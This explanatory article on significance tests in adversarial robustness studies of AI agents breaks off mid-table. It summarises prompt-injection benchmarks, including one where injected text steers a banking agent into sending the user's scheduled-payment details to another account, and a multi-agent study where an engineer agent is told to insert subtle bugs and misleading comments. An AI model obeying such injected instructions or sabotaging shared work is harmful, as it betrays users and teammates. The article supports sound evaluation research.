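# Statistical significance testing in adversarial robustness studies of AI agents

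## What is compared, and how a paired test works

Adversarial robustness studies use statistical significance tests to judge whether a difference between two AI systems under attack is larger than chance would produce. In a typical study, researchers build a defence for an AI agent, run the agent with and without it, count how often attacks succeed and how often the agent finishes its work, and compute a p-value for each difference. These tests include Student's t-test, which dates from 1908, and the McNemar test, which dates from 1947 and suits yes-or-no outcomes.

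An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that can act through tools, such as by reading email, searching files, booking hotels or moving money. In *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe the usual cycle, in which a system prompt fixes the agent's role, the user gives an instruction, and the agent retrieves stored material from memory, plans, and calls external tools. Each step takes in text, and an attacker who can write some of that text can try to steer the agent, which is called prompt injection. The attacker can add an instruction to the user's prompt (direct injection) or place it in something that a tool returns, such as a web page or an email (indirect injection).

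In a banking example from *ASPI*, a prompt injection benchmark (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026), the user wants the agent to check and update next month's rent payment. The attacker wants it to send another account a transaction containing an overview of the user's scheduled payments. Scoring functions separately check whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's.

### The four cells

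Researchers usually run two agents, one undefended and one defended, on the same tasks, both without an attack (the clean condition) and with one (the attacked condition). This makes four cells. The clean cells yield clean utility, the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes. The attacked cells yield utility under attack and the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. ASR and utility under attack need not add up to 100%, because an agent can update the rent and also send the attacker's transaction. Sehwag and colleagues found that agents under attack often pursue both goals.

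Their results for one model, Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, fill all four cells. The defence is a prompt guard, a classifier that screens incoming messages and replaces any suspicious segment with a marker. The attack arrives in the reply to a question the agent asked its user.

| | Clean condition | Attacked condition |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent | utility 78.7% | ASR 24.3%, utility 69.3% |
| Agent with prompt guard | utility 43.0% | ASR 12.3%, utility 39.6% |

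The defence lowers the ASR by 12 points, but it also lowers clean utility, measured when nobody attacks, by 35.7 points and utility under attack by 29.7 points. A user of the guarded agent therefore gets less work done even during an attack, which is when the guard is meant to help.

One can also compare the two conditions within a single agent. The drop from clean utility to utility under attack measures how much the attack harms the user's work. The drop is 9.4 points without the guard and 3.4 with it, which gives a difference of differences of 6 points in the guard's favour. This is not clear evidence that the guard succeeds, because the guarded agent had little utility left to lose. ASR has a similar weakness, since an agent that rarely completes any task will also rarely complete the attacker's. Sehwag and colleagues therefore treat a low ASR as less informative when a model's utility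 is also low.

### Null hypothesis, p-value and confidence interval

A defence that lowers the ASR from 40% to 28% over 100 attacked cases might not lower it over another 100. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. An agent then has a true ASR, which is its rate over the whole population, and the rate on 100 cases is an estimate of it that would vary a little from draw to draw.

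The null hypothesis is that both agents have the same ASR over the whole population. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05, which means they accept a false positive, or type I error, in up to one in twenty of the comparisons where no true difference exists.

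The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the defence does nothing. People often misread it as the probability that the defence does nothing, given the data. The difference between these probabilities depends on how many of the defences being tested work. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate defences lower the ASR, and a test detects a true effect 80% of the time (this is its power) and flags a useless defence 5% of the time. The test will flag an average of 8 of the 10 good defences and 4.5 of the 90 useless ones. More than a third of the significant results then belong to defences that do nothing, although every one of them has p below 0.05.

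A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true difference. If researchers repeated the whole study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. Miller's formula for the interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the standard deviation the estimate would have over many repeated draws. When the p-value comes from the same standard error and the same normal curve, the interval excludes zero exactly when p is below 0.05. The interval is still worth reporting with the p-value because two non-significant results can have very different intervals, such as −1 to 25 points and −1 to 1 point, and only the first is compatible with a large difference.

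### One hundred attacked cases

The two rates, 40% and 28%, do not fix the p-value. It also depends on how the outcomes line up case by case. Take these invented counts:

| | Attack succeeds on defended agent | Attack fails on defended agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds on undefended agent | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Attack fails on undefended agent | 8 | 52 | 60 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

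Four standard tests give these results on the same table:

| Test | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | t = 2.32 | about 0.02 |
| McNemar test | z = 2.27 | about 0.02 |
| Exact McNemar test | 8 of 28 discordant pairs | about 0.036 |
| Unpaired test of two proportions | z = 1.79 | about 0.07 |

The observed fall is 12 points in every row, and only the standard used to judge it changes. The conventional 0.05 threshold happens to separate the last row from the others.

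### The paired t-test

For each case, write 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one, and subtract the defended agent's outcome from the undefended agent's. The difference is +1 in the 20 cases where the attack succeeded only on the undefended agent, −1 in the 8 cases where it succeeded only on the defended agent, and 0 in the remaining 72. The mean difference is 12/100 = 0.12, the same 12 points as before. (The procedure for utility is identical, with 1 for a completed task.)

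The paired t-test compares this mean with the amount by which it would vary from draw to draw. If the n differences are independent draws with variance σ², their sum has variance nσ². The mean is the sum divided by n, so its variance is nσ²/n², or σ²/n. Nobody knows σ, so the test puts the standard deviation s of the observed differences in its place:

t = mean difference / (s / √n)

Under the null hypothesis, the expected mean difference is zero and t follows Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The t distribution is exact if the differences are normally distributed and approximate if n is large. Differences that can only be −1, 0 or 1 are not normally distributed, so the test here relies on n being large enough. In the example, s is 0.518 and s/√n is 0.0518, so t = 0.12/0.0518 = 2.32. The 95% confidence interval for the mean difference runs from about 2 to 22 percentage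 points.

The standard error formula s/√n assumes that cases are independent. Cases that share a task or scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so s/√n usually understates the true standard error for them.

### Why pairing helps, and when it does not

The unpaired test treats the two rates as if they came from two separate sets of 100 cases. It pools them to 34% and takes √(2 × 0.34 × 0.66 / 100) = 0.067 as the standard error, against 0.052 for the paired test. The gap comes from an identity for the variance of a difference. With A for the outcome on the undefended agent and B for the outcome on the defended one,

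Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The unpaired test leaves out the last term. In the example, Var(A) is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.240 and Var(B) is 0.28 × 0.72 = 0.202, and their sum is 0.442. The covariance is the share of cases in which the attack succeeds on both agents minus the share expected if the two outcomes were unrelated, or 0.20 − 0.40 × 0.28 = 0.088. Subtracting twice the covariance leaves 0.266, a 40% reduction.

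A positive covariance is the normal state of affairs for a defence. The defended agent is usually the same model with something added, so mostly the same cases are hard for it, and subtracting case by case removes the difficulty that both agents share. Miller describes the gain as "free", since it requires no extra runs, and recommends paired standard errors wherever they are practicable. (His own illustration, with two equally variable scores and a correlation of 0.5, puts the saving in variance at a third. By his formula it is a half.)

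The covariance can also be negative. If each agent is weak where the other is strong, the correct standard error is larger than the unpaired one, and the unpaired test is too lenient. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, simulated this case while evaluating five tests of which of two learning algorithms is more accurate. He gave two algorithms the same overall error rate but made each weak on the half of the population where the other was strong. Any sample with a few too many cases from one half then favoured one algorithm, and the unpaired test of two proportions produced more false positives than its nominal rate allows.

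Dietterich found the opposite fault with real algorithms and realistic data sets, where the unpaired test kept its false positives within bounds but had low power. He saw no justification for ever using the uncorrected unpaired test on a shared test set. Low power is the more likely fault for agents, because a defended agent and its undefended version have so much in common. In the example, pairing lowers the p-value from 0.07 to 0.02.

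### The McNemar test

Dietterich recommended the McNemar test for algorithms that an experimenter can run only once. It uses only the discordant pairs, the cases in which the two agents have different outcomes. In the other 72 cases, the attack either succeeded on both agents or failed on both. Newcombe (1998) calls such pairs "uninformative" because they don't help determine which agent is safer.

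Let b be the number of cases in which the attack succeeds only on the undefended agent, here 20, and c the number in which it succeeds only on the defended one, here 8. If the null hypothesis is true, a discordant pair is as likely to fall one way as the other, so b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. Such a count has mean (b + c)/2 and standard deviation √(b + c)/2. Subtracting the mean from b leaves (b − c)/2, and dividing that by the standard deviation gives

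z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

For large counts z follows the standard normal distribution. In the example it is 12/√28 = 2.27.

Dietterich showed what the unpaired test misses with two tables that had the same difference in error rates. One had many discordant pairs in a fairly even split, and the McNemar test found no significant difference. The other had few discordant pairs in a lopsided split, and the difference was extremely significant. The same can happen when the ASR is 40% for an undefended agent and 28% for a defended one. If all 28 successful attacks on the defended agent also succeed on the undefended one, the split is 12 to 0 and p is about 0.0005. If none of them do, the split is 40 to 28 and p is about 0.15. Readers cannot run the paired test if a paper reports only the two rates, because the test requires b and c.

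The paired t-test nearly reproduces the McNemar result because the two have almost the same ingredients. Each discordant pair adds 1 to the sum of squared differences, so that sum is b + c = 28. The McNemar test measures spread around zero, the expected difference under the null hypothesis, and keeps the 28. The t-test measures spread around the observed mean of 0.12 and so subtracts (b − c)²/n = 1.44, which makes its standard error slightly smaller and its statistic slightly larger. In general

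t² = z² (n − 1) / (n − z²)

and with a large n and a moderate z the two are hard to tell apart. A researcher who runs a paired t-test on outcomes of 0 and 1 has therefore made no great error, provided that there are plenty of discordant pairs.

### The exact form

Both of these tests lay a smooth curve over a count that moves in whole steps. The exact McNemar test adds up the coin-toss probabilities themselves: the chance of 8 or fewer tails in 28 tosses, doubled because a lopsided result in the other direction would have counted too. With C(28, i) for the number of ways to choose i tosses out of 28,

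p = 2 × [C(28, 0) + C(28, 1) + … + C(28, 8)] / 2²⁸ = 0.036

The exact p-value is larger than the approximate one because it changes in steps. With 28 discordant pairs, a 20 to 8 split gives 0.036, a 19 to 9 split gives 0.087, and no split gives a value in between. Rejecting the null hypothesis whenever p is below 0.05 therefore gives a false positive rate of only 3.6%, not 5%. The example is also fragile, since one discordant case falling the other way would have raised the exact p-value above 0.05.

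Statisticians disagree about whether this strictness is desirable. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the false-positive rates of five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5%, the exact test gave false positives 2.0% of the time on average and never more than 3.7%. The plain z version averaged 4.3% and went over 5% in 29% of the scenarios, though never beyond 5.4%. In one of their medical examples, 16 of 161 cancer patients improved to a complete response after a further round of therapy, while 6 who had a complete response lost it. The z version gives p = 0.033 and the exact test p = 0.053, so the difference is significant at 5% only with the z version.

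Fagerland and colleagues advise against reporting the exact test and prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. In the 100-case example, this lowers the p-value from 0.036 to 0.024, close to that of the z version. The mid-p test isn't guaranteed to keep the false positive rate within 5%, but it did so in all their scenarios.

### Exact McNemar tests on agents

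Sehwag and colleagues chose the exact test for their agents because it remains valid when samples are small or discordant pairs are rare. Their main comparison tests whether an agent becomes easier to hijack when it has to ask its user for a missing detail. They built 728 cases on AgentDojo, an existing simulated environment with office, messaging, travel and banking tools. They removed one necessary detail from each user request, such as the word "Yoga" from a question about the time of the next yoga class.

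Ten models then faced the same attacker goals in two settings. In the execution setting, the agent had the full request, and the attack was in the output of an ordinary tool. In the clarification setting, the agent had the shortened request, and the attack came with the answer to a question the agent had asked. This comparison pairs two attacked settings of the same agent instead of a defended agent with an undefended one, but the calculation is the same, and b and c are the numbers of cases in which the attack worked in only one setting.

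For nine of the ten models, the attack success rate was higher in the clarification setting. The paired differences range from 4.9 points for GPT-5.5 to 46.3 points for Kimi K2.5, each with p below 0.001. With differences this large, the choice of paired test hardly matters.

For Claude Opus 4.7, however, subtracting the two overall ASRs gives the wrong sign. The overall ASR is 2.1% in the execution setting and 2.2% in the clarification setting, but the paired difference is −0.9 points. The 2.1% covers all 728 cases, whereas the 2.2% covers only the 63.6% in which the model asked a question. The paired difference compares those same cases in both settings.

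The 95% confidence interval for this fall runs from −1.9 to −0.2 points and so excludes zero, yet the exact p-value is 0.125. The percentages imply that the model asked a question in about 463 cases, and 0.9% of 463 is about 4 cases. Four discordant pairs that all change in the same direction give an exact p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125.

The interval comes from a different procedure, the paired bootstrap. It draws 1,000 new samples of 463 from the observed differences, with replacement, computes the mean of each, and keeps the middle 95% of those means. Four of the observed differences are −1 and none are +1, so a sample's mean is zero only if the sample includes none of the four discordant cases. That happens in roughly 2% of samples, just under the 2.5% that the procedure cuts off at the upper end.

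The exact test is the better guide here. Four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight, so this result is no evidence that clarification makes the model safer. The approximate tests would have been misleading, since the McNemar z is 2.00 and the paired t is 2.01, both with p just under 0.05. Even the more lenient mid-p version of the exact test gives 0.0625. No exact p-value can fall below 0.05 with fewer than six discordant pairs, because five that all agree still give 0.0625. This constrains studies of strong agents, where attacks may almost never succeed in either condition and hundreds of cases may leave only a handful of discordant pairs.

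In the most extreme case, there are no discordant pairs. No attack through an ordinary tool succeeded against GPT-5.4, whether or not the model had first asked a question. The test is undefined when b + c = 0, and Sehwag and colleagues report no p-value. Their bootstrap interval for the same comparison runs from 0.0 to 0.0, which is too narrow, because about 590 cases with no discordant pairs are compatible with a true discordance rate of up to roughly half a percent.

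The McNemar test also cannot handle a difference of differences, such as the change in the attack's effect from one delivery channel to another. For a single case, this difference can be any whole number from −2 to 2, so there is no simple two-way split to compare with coin tosses. Sehwag and colleagues give only a bootstrap interval for this difference. A paired t-test on the same values would also work in a large sample.

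These calculations account for only one source of chance, the draw of cases. Dietterich listed internal randomness in the algorithm as another, and considered the McNemar test appropriate only when the experimenter believes this randomness is small. That belief is harder to justify for LLM agents than for most algorithms. Sehwag and colleagues ran their reasoning models without a random seed and at temperature 1.0, or at the provider's default where that was fixed, so a second run could reverse some outcomes. Single runs are understandable, since each model needed about 18,000 agent calls and between 8 and 40 hours. Many of the 728 cases also share a user task, so they are not independent. The paper's main table of paired differences covers three comparisons for each of ten models, so one or two of the 30 p-values might fall below 0.05 by chance even if there were no true differences.

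## Paired t-tests on robot-control models under noise and image attacks

The McNemar test works on individual yes-or-no outcomes. Many studies instead average each batch of runs into a success rate and compare those rates in pairs, using a paired t-test or a similar test. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) did this for agents that control a robot arm in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, and published enough detail for a reader to reconstruct most of their p-values.

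Trinh and colleagues wanted to know whether reasoning before acting makes a robot harder to disturb. They compared three vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction (such as "pick up the tomato sauce and place it in the basket") into movements of a robot arm. OpenVLA-OFT, with about 7 billion parameters, computes the movement directly. DeepThinkVLA (3 billion) first writes a plan in words. RD-VLA (0.5 billion) sends its internal representation through the same block of computation 12 times before acting, without writing anything.

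### Twelve averages per condition

The main runs use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks. For each model and condition, Trinh and colleagues ran every task for five episodes with each of three random seeds. They averaged the success rate over the 50 episodes that shared a suite and a seed, which gave 12 averages (4 suites × 3 seeds) from 600 episodes.

The noise condition adds random Gaussian noise to the camera images. In the two image attacks, an attacker with access to the model's internals changes the images to push the model's output away from what it would have been, shifting each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD-10) does it in ten smaller steps.

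| Success rate (%) | Clean | Noise | FGSM | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.5 | 89.0 | 83.5 | 18.2 |
| DeepThinkVLA | 93.0 | 92.7 | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| RD-VLA | 89.2 | 14.8 | 65.2 | 0.0 |

(RD-VLA's FGSM figure comes from a weaker attack, since Trinh and colleagues computed those images on DeepThinkVLA and reused them.)

The attacker here only wants the robot to fail, so the robot's success rate measures utility and there is no separate attack success rate (ASR). The comparisons involve no defence, and each pairs one model's averages in two conditions or two models' averages in the same condition.

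For each comparison, Trinh and colleagues subtracted the averages suite by suite and seed by seed. They then ran a Shapiro-Wilk test on the differences, whose null hypothesis is that the values come from a normal distribution. If it did not reject normality, they used the paired t-test, and if it did, they used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Finally, they applied the Holm correction to all 13 comparisons together, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 13, the next by 12 and so on. These are the main rows:

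| Comparison | Success rates (%) | Test | Corrected p | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepThinkVLA and RD-VLA, noise | 92.7, 14.8 | paired t | < 0.001 | 6.50 |
| OpenVLA-OFT and RD-VLA, noise | 89.0, 14.8 | Wilcoxon | 0.0049 | 6.58 |
| DeepThinkVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, noise | 92.7, 89.0 | Wilcoxon | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| RD-VLA, clean and noise | 89.2, 14.8 | Wilcoxon | 0.0044 | 5.52 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, clean and noise | 96.5, 89.0 | Wilcoxon | 0.0039 | 3.65 |
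| OpenVLA-OFT, clean and FGSM | 96.5, 83.5 | Wilcoxon | 0.0078 | 0.68 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, clean and PGD-10 | 96.5, 18.2 | Wilcoxon | 0.0029 | 6.43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, FGSM and PGD-10 | 83.5, 18.2 | Wilcoxon | 0.0049 | 2.90 |

Noise degrades RD-VLA so much that the effect is obvious without a significance test. The OpenVLA-OFT results are more surprising. Its performance falls by 7.5 points under noise and 78.3 points under PGD-10, yet the two p-values are nearly the same, and the 13-point fall under FGSM has a larger p-value than the 7.5-point fall under noise.

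### The smallest p-value a Wilcoxon test can give

The Wilcoxon test replaces the 12 differences with their ranks by size, ignoring their signs, from 1 for the smallest to 12 for the largest. (The usual procedure drops any difference of exactly zero.) It then adds up the ranks of the positive differences. Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, notes that Wilcoxon's aim was to simplify calculation in the days before computers.

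If an attack has no effect, each rank is equally likely to be positive or negative, so all 2¹² = 4,096 patterns of signs are equally likely. In the two most extreme patterns, all 12 signs are the same and the rank sum is 78 or 0. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/4096, or 0.00049. If all 12 averages fall, the test gives this p-value no matter how far they fall.

Most of the Wilcoxon results in the study are at this minimum. Five comparisons have the same uncorrected p-value, 2/4096, which was multiplied by 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 only because the correction had to put the tied values in some order. The corrected values 0.0029, 0.0039 and 0.0044 come from multiplying by 6, 8 and 9. Holm's method has a further step that keeps each corrected p-value from dropping below the one before it. With that step, all five corrected values would be 0.0049, and the 7.5-point and 78.3-point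 falls would have the same p-value.

The comparison of FGSM with PGD-10 gives the next possible p-value up, 0.0049. This is 5 × 4/4096, where 4/4096 is the p-value when 11 differences have the same sign and only the smallest has the opposite sign. In the suite of long tasks, OpenVLA-OFT's published success rate under FGSM averages 56.7% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 49.1 points, which fits rates of 0%, 84% and 86%. In the seed with 0%, the ten-step PGD-10 attack cannot have done more damage than the one-step FGSM attack, so that pair is the exception.

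With too few pairs, the Wilcoxon test's minimum p-value can rule out significance before anyone runs the experiment. With 12 pairs, a result can still be significant after correction for 13 tests, since 13 × 0.00049 is about 0.006. With eight pairs, the minimum is 2/256, or 0.0078, and none of the 13 tests could be significant after correction. With five pairs, even a single test cannot reach 0.05, and the same is true of the exact McNemar test with five discordant pairs. Urbano simulated 100,000 samples of five pairs from each of several distributions, and the Wilcoxon test never rejected the null hypothesis.

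### Cohen's d on averages

An effect size is meant to show how large a difference is, which a p-value does not. Cohen's d divides the difference between two means by a standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, 0.8 is a large effect, so values of 3.65 and 6.43 look very large.

The published values of d are consistent with a standard deviation taken over the 12 averages in each condition, pooled across the two conditions. Averages vary much less than single episodes. At a success rate of 89%, a single episode, which either succeeds or fails, has a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. The average of 50 independent episodes has a standard deviation of 31/√50, or 4.4 points. Dividing by 4.4 instead of 31 makes d about seven times as large. If Trinh and colleagues had run 200 episodes per average instead of 50, d could have doubled with no change in the robot's behavior.

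Taking the standard deviation over single episodes gives more modest values:

| Comparison | Difference (points) | d on averages | d on episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepThinkVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, noise | 3.7 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, clean and noise | 7.5 | 3.65 | 0.29 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, clean and FGSM | 13.0 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, clean and PGD-10 | 78.3 | 6.43 | 2.6 |

The published d for the 13-point fall is less than a fifth of the d for the 7.5-point fall, because the one collapsed seed inflates the spread of the FGSM averages. When d is calculated from individual episodes, the larger fall has the larger d. The 3.7-point gap between DeepThinkVLA and OpenVLA-OFT counts as a large effect when d is calculated from averages, but a tiny one when it is calculated from episodes. The difference in percentage points, with a confidence interval, would be easier to interpret than either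 version of d.

### Choosing a test by a normality check

Twelve values give the Shapiro-Wilk check very little information about the shape of a distribution. Frumento (2023), in *Against normality testing*, argues that such checks are pointless because real data are never exactly normal. If so, the result of a check depends mainly on the sample size. It tends to miss departures from normality in small samples, where they could make a t-test unreliable, and to detect them in large samples, where they hardly matter.

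In his simulations with strongly skewed (exponential) data, the Shapiro-Wilk test rejected normality 27% of the time with 10 values and 70% with 20. For a milder skew, the rates were 15% and 43%. With 12 values, the check would therefore miss many skewed distributions.

The choice of test can also decide whether a result is significant. The uncorrected Wilcoxon p-value for OpenVLA-OFT under FGSM is about 0.002. Judging by the published standard errors, a paired t-test on the same averages would have given a p-value between 0.09 and 0.16. The difference comes from the collapsed seed, without which the FGSM average would rise from 83.5% to about 91%. The Wilcoxon test only gives that seed a rank of 12, whereas in the t-test it inflates both the mean drop and the standard error. Both results are reasonable, because nearly all the averages fell but the true average fall could be far from 13 points.

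The procedure did little harm in Frumento's own simulations. When he used the check to choose between a t-test and a rank test, the false positive rate stayed between 4% and 5% for all six distributions and all sample sizes. He compared two independent groups, so his rank test was the unpaired counterpart of the signed-rank test. He still objects to the check and recommends using a rank test almost always.

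Urbano recommends the t-test over the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The Wilcoxon test assumes that the differences are symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis, and he simulated skewed differences whose true mean was zero. At a nominal 5% level, the Wilcoxon test rejected the null hypothesis 11.7% of the time with 50 pairs and 62.9% with 500, while the t-test rejected it 5.6% and 5.2% of the time. The Wilcoxon test's rejection rate rose because more data made it better at detecting the asymmetry.

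The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to because their null hypotheses differ. Frumento drew both groups from the same distribution, so the difference between two draws is always symmetrically distributed. Urbano let the distributions differ in shape while keeping the means equal. Frumento also recommends a t-test to readers who only want to compare means.

If an attack has no effect on a robot, the paired differences are symmetric, so the Wilcoxon test is a valid test of that hypothesis. The hypothesis that the attack does not lower the average success rate is weaker and does not imply symmetry. An attack could slightly help most suites and ruin one, and the Wilcoxon test could then reject for a reason other than a lower average. A researcher who cares about the average should choose the t-test before seeing the data and report the Wilcoxon result beside it. Trinh and colleagues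 report both tests in one place, where the p-values are 0.35 and 0.59 and lead to the same conclusion.

### Three seeds in one suite

Both tests treat the 12 differences as independent, but the three seeds in a suite share the same ten tasks, so anything that makes those tasks easy or hard to disrupt affects all three. Pairing does not remove differences between suites in how much performance drops. Under noise, for example, RD-VLA completes none of the object suite and about 20% of each of the others.

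OpenVLA-OFT under noise is an extreme case. Its average success rate is 90% in two suites and 88% in the other two, with an overall standard error of 0.3 points. Each of the 12 averages (one per seed in each suite) covers 50 episodes, so it can only change in steps of 2 points. The standard error can be this small only if all three seeds gave the same success rate in every suite. If the episodes were independent, three seeds would agree exactly in any one suite only about 2% of the time.

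A more cautious analysis averages over the seeds and tests the four suites. The Wilcoxon test can't reach significance at the 0.05 level with only four pairs, since its smallest possible p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. The paired t-test can, but it relies heavily on normality. For DeepThinkVLA against RD-VLA under noise, it gives t ≈ 12 on 3 degrees of freedom and p ≈ 0.001. The paper reports two different sets of suite averages for DeepThinkVLA under noise, but both give roughly these values. The evidence for RD-VLA's collapse under noise therefore doesn't depend on treating the seeds as independent.

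The evidence for smaller effects is weaker. For OpenVLA-OFT's 7.5-point fall, the published standard errors are consistent with a p-value as high as about 0.04 on four suites, which would probably not remain significant after correcting for 13 tests. The fall may still be real, but the p-value of 0.0039 overstates the evidence for it beyond these suites.

The evidence for ranking the two sturdier models is even weaker. Trinh and colleagues report a bootstrap probability of 0.997 that DeepThinkVLA beats OpenVLA-OFT and that both beat RD-VLA, which fits poorly with their p-value of 0.30 for the gap between the first two. The bootstrap figure is not corrected for multiple tests, and if the procedure resampled the 12 averages as independent values, it also counted every suite three times. OpenVLA-OFT is ahead of DeepThinkVLA in one of the four suites. In the main text, Trinh and colleagues more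 carefully call the gap inconclusive.

### The episodes behind an average

Each average counts as one value in these tests, whether it covers five episodes or 5,000. The 12 pairs therefore don't show how many episodes the robot ran, and a study can look smaller than it is. In the same study, Trinh and colleagues tested one question both on averages and on single episodes, so the two approaches can be compared directly.

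They suppressed DeepThinkVLA's written plan to see whether the plan protects it from noise. The success rate under noise was 92.7% with the plan and 91.2% without it. On the 12 averages the paired t-test gives p = 0.35, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about −1.9 to 4.9 points. They then matched 700 episodes one to one. In 31 pairs the robot succeeded only with the plan, and in 21 only without it, so the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.21. The confidence interval runs from −0.6 to 3.5 points. (The design provides only 600 episodes. DeepThinkVLA's row for clean images against noise likewise has 13 pairs where the design provides 12, so some extra runs seem to have entered. Its p-value of 0.89 is no proof that noise does nothing.)

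The episode-level interval is narrower, but it treats 700 episodes from 40 tasks as independent. Researchers can legitimately avoid that assumption by averaging within units that are independent of one another. The spread between those averages then includes every source of chance that differs between units, and the number of episodes affects only how much each average varies by chance. In the robot study, however, the averages within a suite are not independent.

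A paired t-test on the averages of the 40 tasks, each with 15 episodes per condition, would have been a better choice. It would have had more values and kept repeated runs of the same task together. It would still not account for what the ten tasks in a suite have in common, but that is a milder problem than counting the same ten tasks three times.

### Ten training runs in a vehicle network

*Amplitude-Belief Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Cyber Defense in Partially Observable V2X Networks* (Shah, Farooq and colleagues, 2026) uses the random seed alone as its unit of analysis, with better justification. The study simulates cars that exchange safety messages with each other and with roadside stations. An attacker switches between harmless behaviour, probing, attacking and evading. The defending agent can't observe which of these the attacker is doing, and has to choose whether to monitor,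 raise an alert, slow a sender's traffic or isolate the sender.

Their own defence, Q-BIRD, is a reinforcement learning agent that represents its uncertainty about the attacker in an unusual way. They compared it with eight alternatives, training and testing every method with the same 10 seeds and running 80 test episodes per seed. Each seed gave one average per method, so each comparison had 10 pairs. Like Trinh and colleagues, they used a paired t-test if the differences looked normal and the Wilcoxon test otherwise. Compared with its closest rival, which tracks the attacker with ordinary probabilities, Q-BIRD lowered average damage from 36.0 to 28.0 and the ASR from 12% to 5%, with p below 0.05.

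The table gives one p-value per rival but lists four metrics (damage, ASR, packet delivery and delay), and the paper does not say which metric the p-value refers to. The three p-values reported as below 0.001 must come from t-tests, because a Wilcoxon test on 10 pairs cannot give a p-value below 2/1024, or about 0.002.

One of the other p-values doesn't fit the damage figures. Against a defence that keeps changing the network's configuration, Q-BIRD lowers damage from 43.0 to 28.0. With the published standard deviations, a paired t-test on damage would give p below 0.001 however the seeds are paired, but the table lists only p < 0.05. That threshold may be a loose bound or may apply to another measure, such as delay. Shah and colleagues mention no correction for the eight comparisons, and readers can't apply one because the p-values appear only as thresholds. The damage variance is also inconsistent,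 falling from 12.0 to 6.0 in the results table but from 37.054 to 3.636 in the discussion.

Still, the seed is a sensible unit for Shah and colleagues' claim. They retrained each method with each seed, so the 10 differences include random variation between training runs. A significant result generalises to further training runs of the same two methods, in the same simulator and against the same attacker. It is not evidence about other attackers, because the simulated attacker moves between its four modes with fixed probabilities, and adding seeds would not change them.

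In the robot study, each seed is another run of an already trained model, so treating seeds as the unit of analysis generalises only to further runs of the same models on the same 40 tasks. A claim about similar new tasks requires tasks as the unit, and a claim about new suites requires suites, of which there are four. A claim about the effect of reasoning type would need several models of each type. Trinh and colleagues have one of each, and they acknowledge that the models also differ in size, training data and underlying vision system. RD-VLA is the only model that reasons in a loop and also the smallest of the three, so no p-value computed from its episodes can show which of these differences explains its results.

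## Sixty tests of a defence for coding agents

Testing a defence against several attacks, on several models and alongside several rival defences quickly produces dozens of p-values. *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares a defence for coding agents with its rivals 60 times for each of two kinds of attack, and reports 54 significant differences for one kind and 31 for the other. These counts depend on which tests are grouped together, and under one defensible grouping none of the 31 differences remains significant.

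Grouping matters because false positives accumulate. If a defence does nothing, each test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of avoiding a false positive, so the chance of at least one false positive in m independent tests is 1 − 0.95ᵐ. That is 40% for 10 tests and 95% for 60, which produce three false positives on average.

Tests within a study are rarely independent, because they share cases, models or baselines. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and compared all six pairs. At least one pair differed significantly in 19.2% of 2,000 simulated studies, whereas six independent tests would give 26.5%. The overlap between tests lowered the rate, but it was still almost four times the nominal 5%.

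Statisticians call a group of tests a family. The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive in the family. The false discovery rate, a more lenient measure, is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. If two of 40 significant results are false positives, the share is only 5%, but a family-wise error has still occurred.

### Three corrections on ten p-values

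Wu and colleagues publish counts of significant results but few individual p-values. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues, 2026) reports all of its p-values, so it is better suited to calculation. The study simulates a software team of five agents running on the same model. Each acts once, in a fixed order, as product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and quality assurance (QA) engineer. The team solves the 164 short Python problems of the HumanEval benchmark. In the attacked condition, the engineer sabotages the work under instructions to insert subtle bugs, such as a loop that stops one step early, and add misleading comments.

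They ran the team on ten models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, with 0.27 to 27 billion parameters. For each model, they used a McNemar test to compare the clean and attacked conditions over the 164 problems. These results use the role prompts of MetaGPT, an existing framework for such teams. "Broken" problems are those the team solved only in the clean condition, and "gained" problems are those it solved only in the attacked one.

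| Rank | Model | Broken / gained | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
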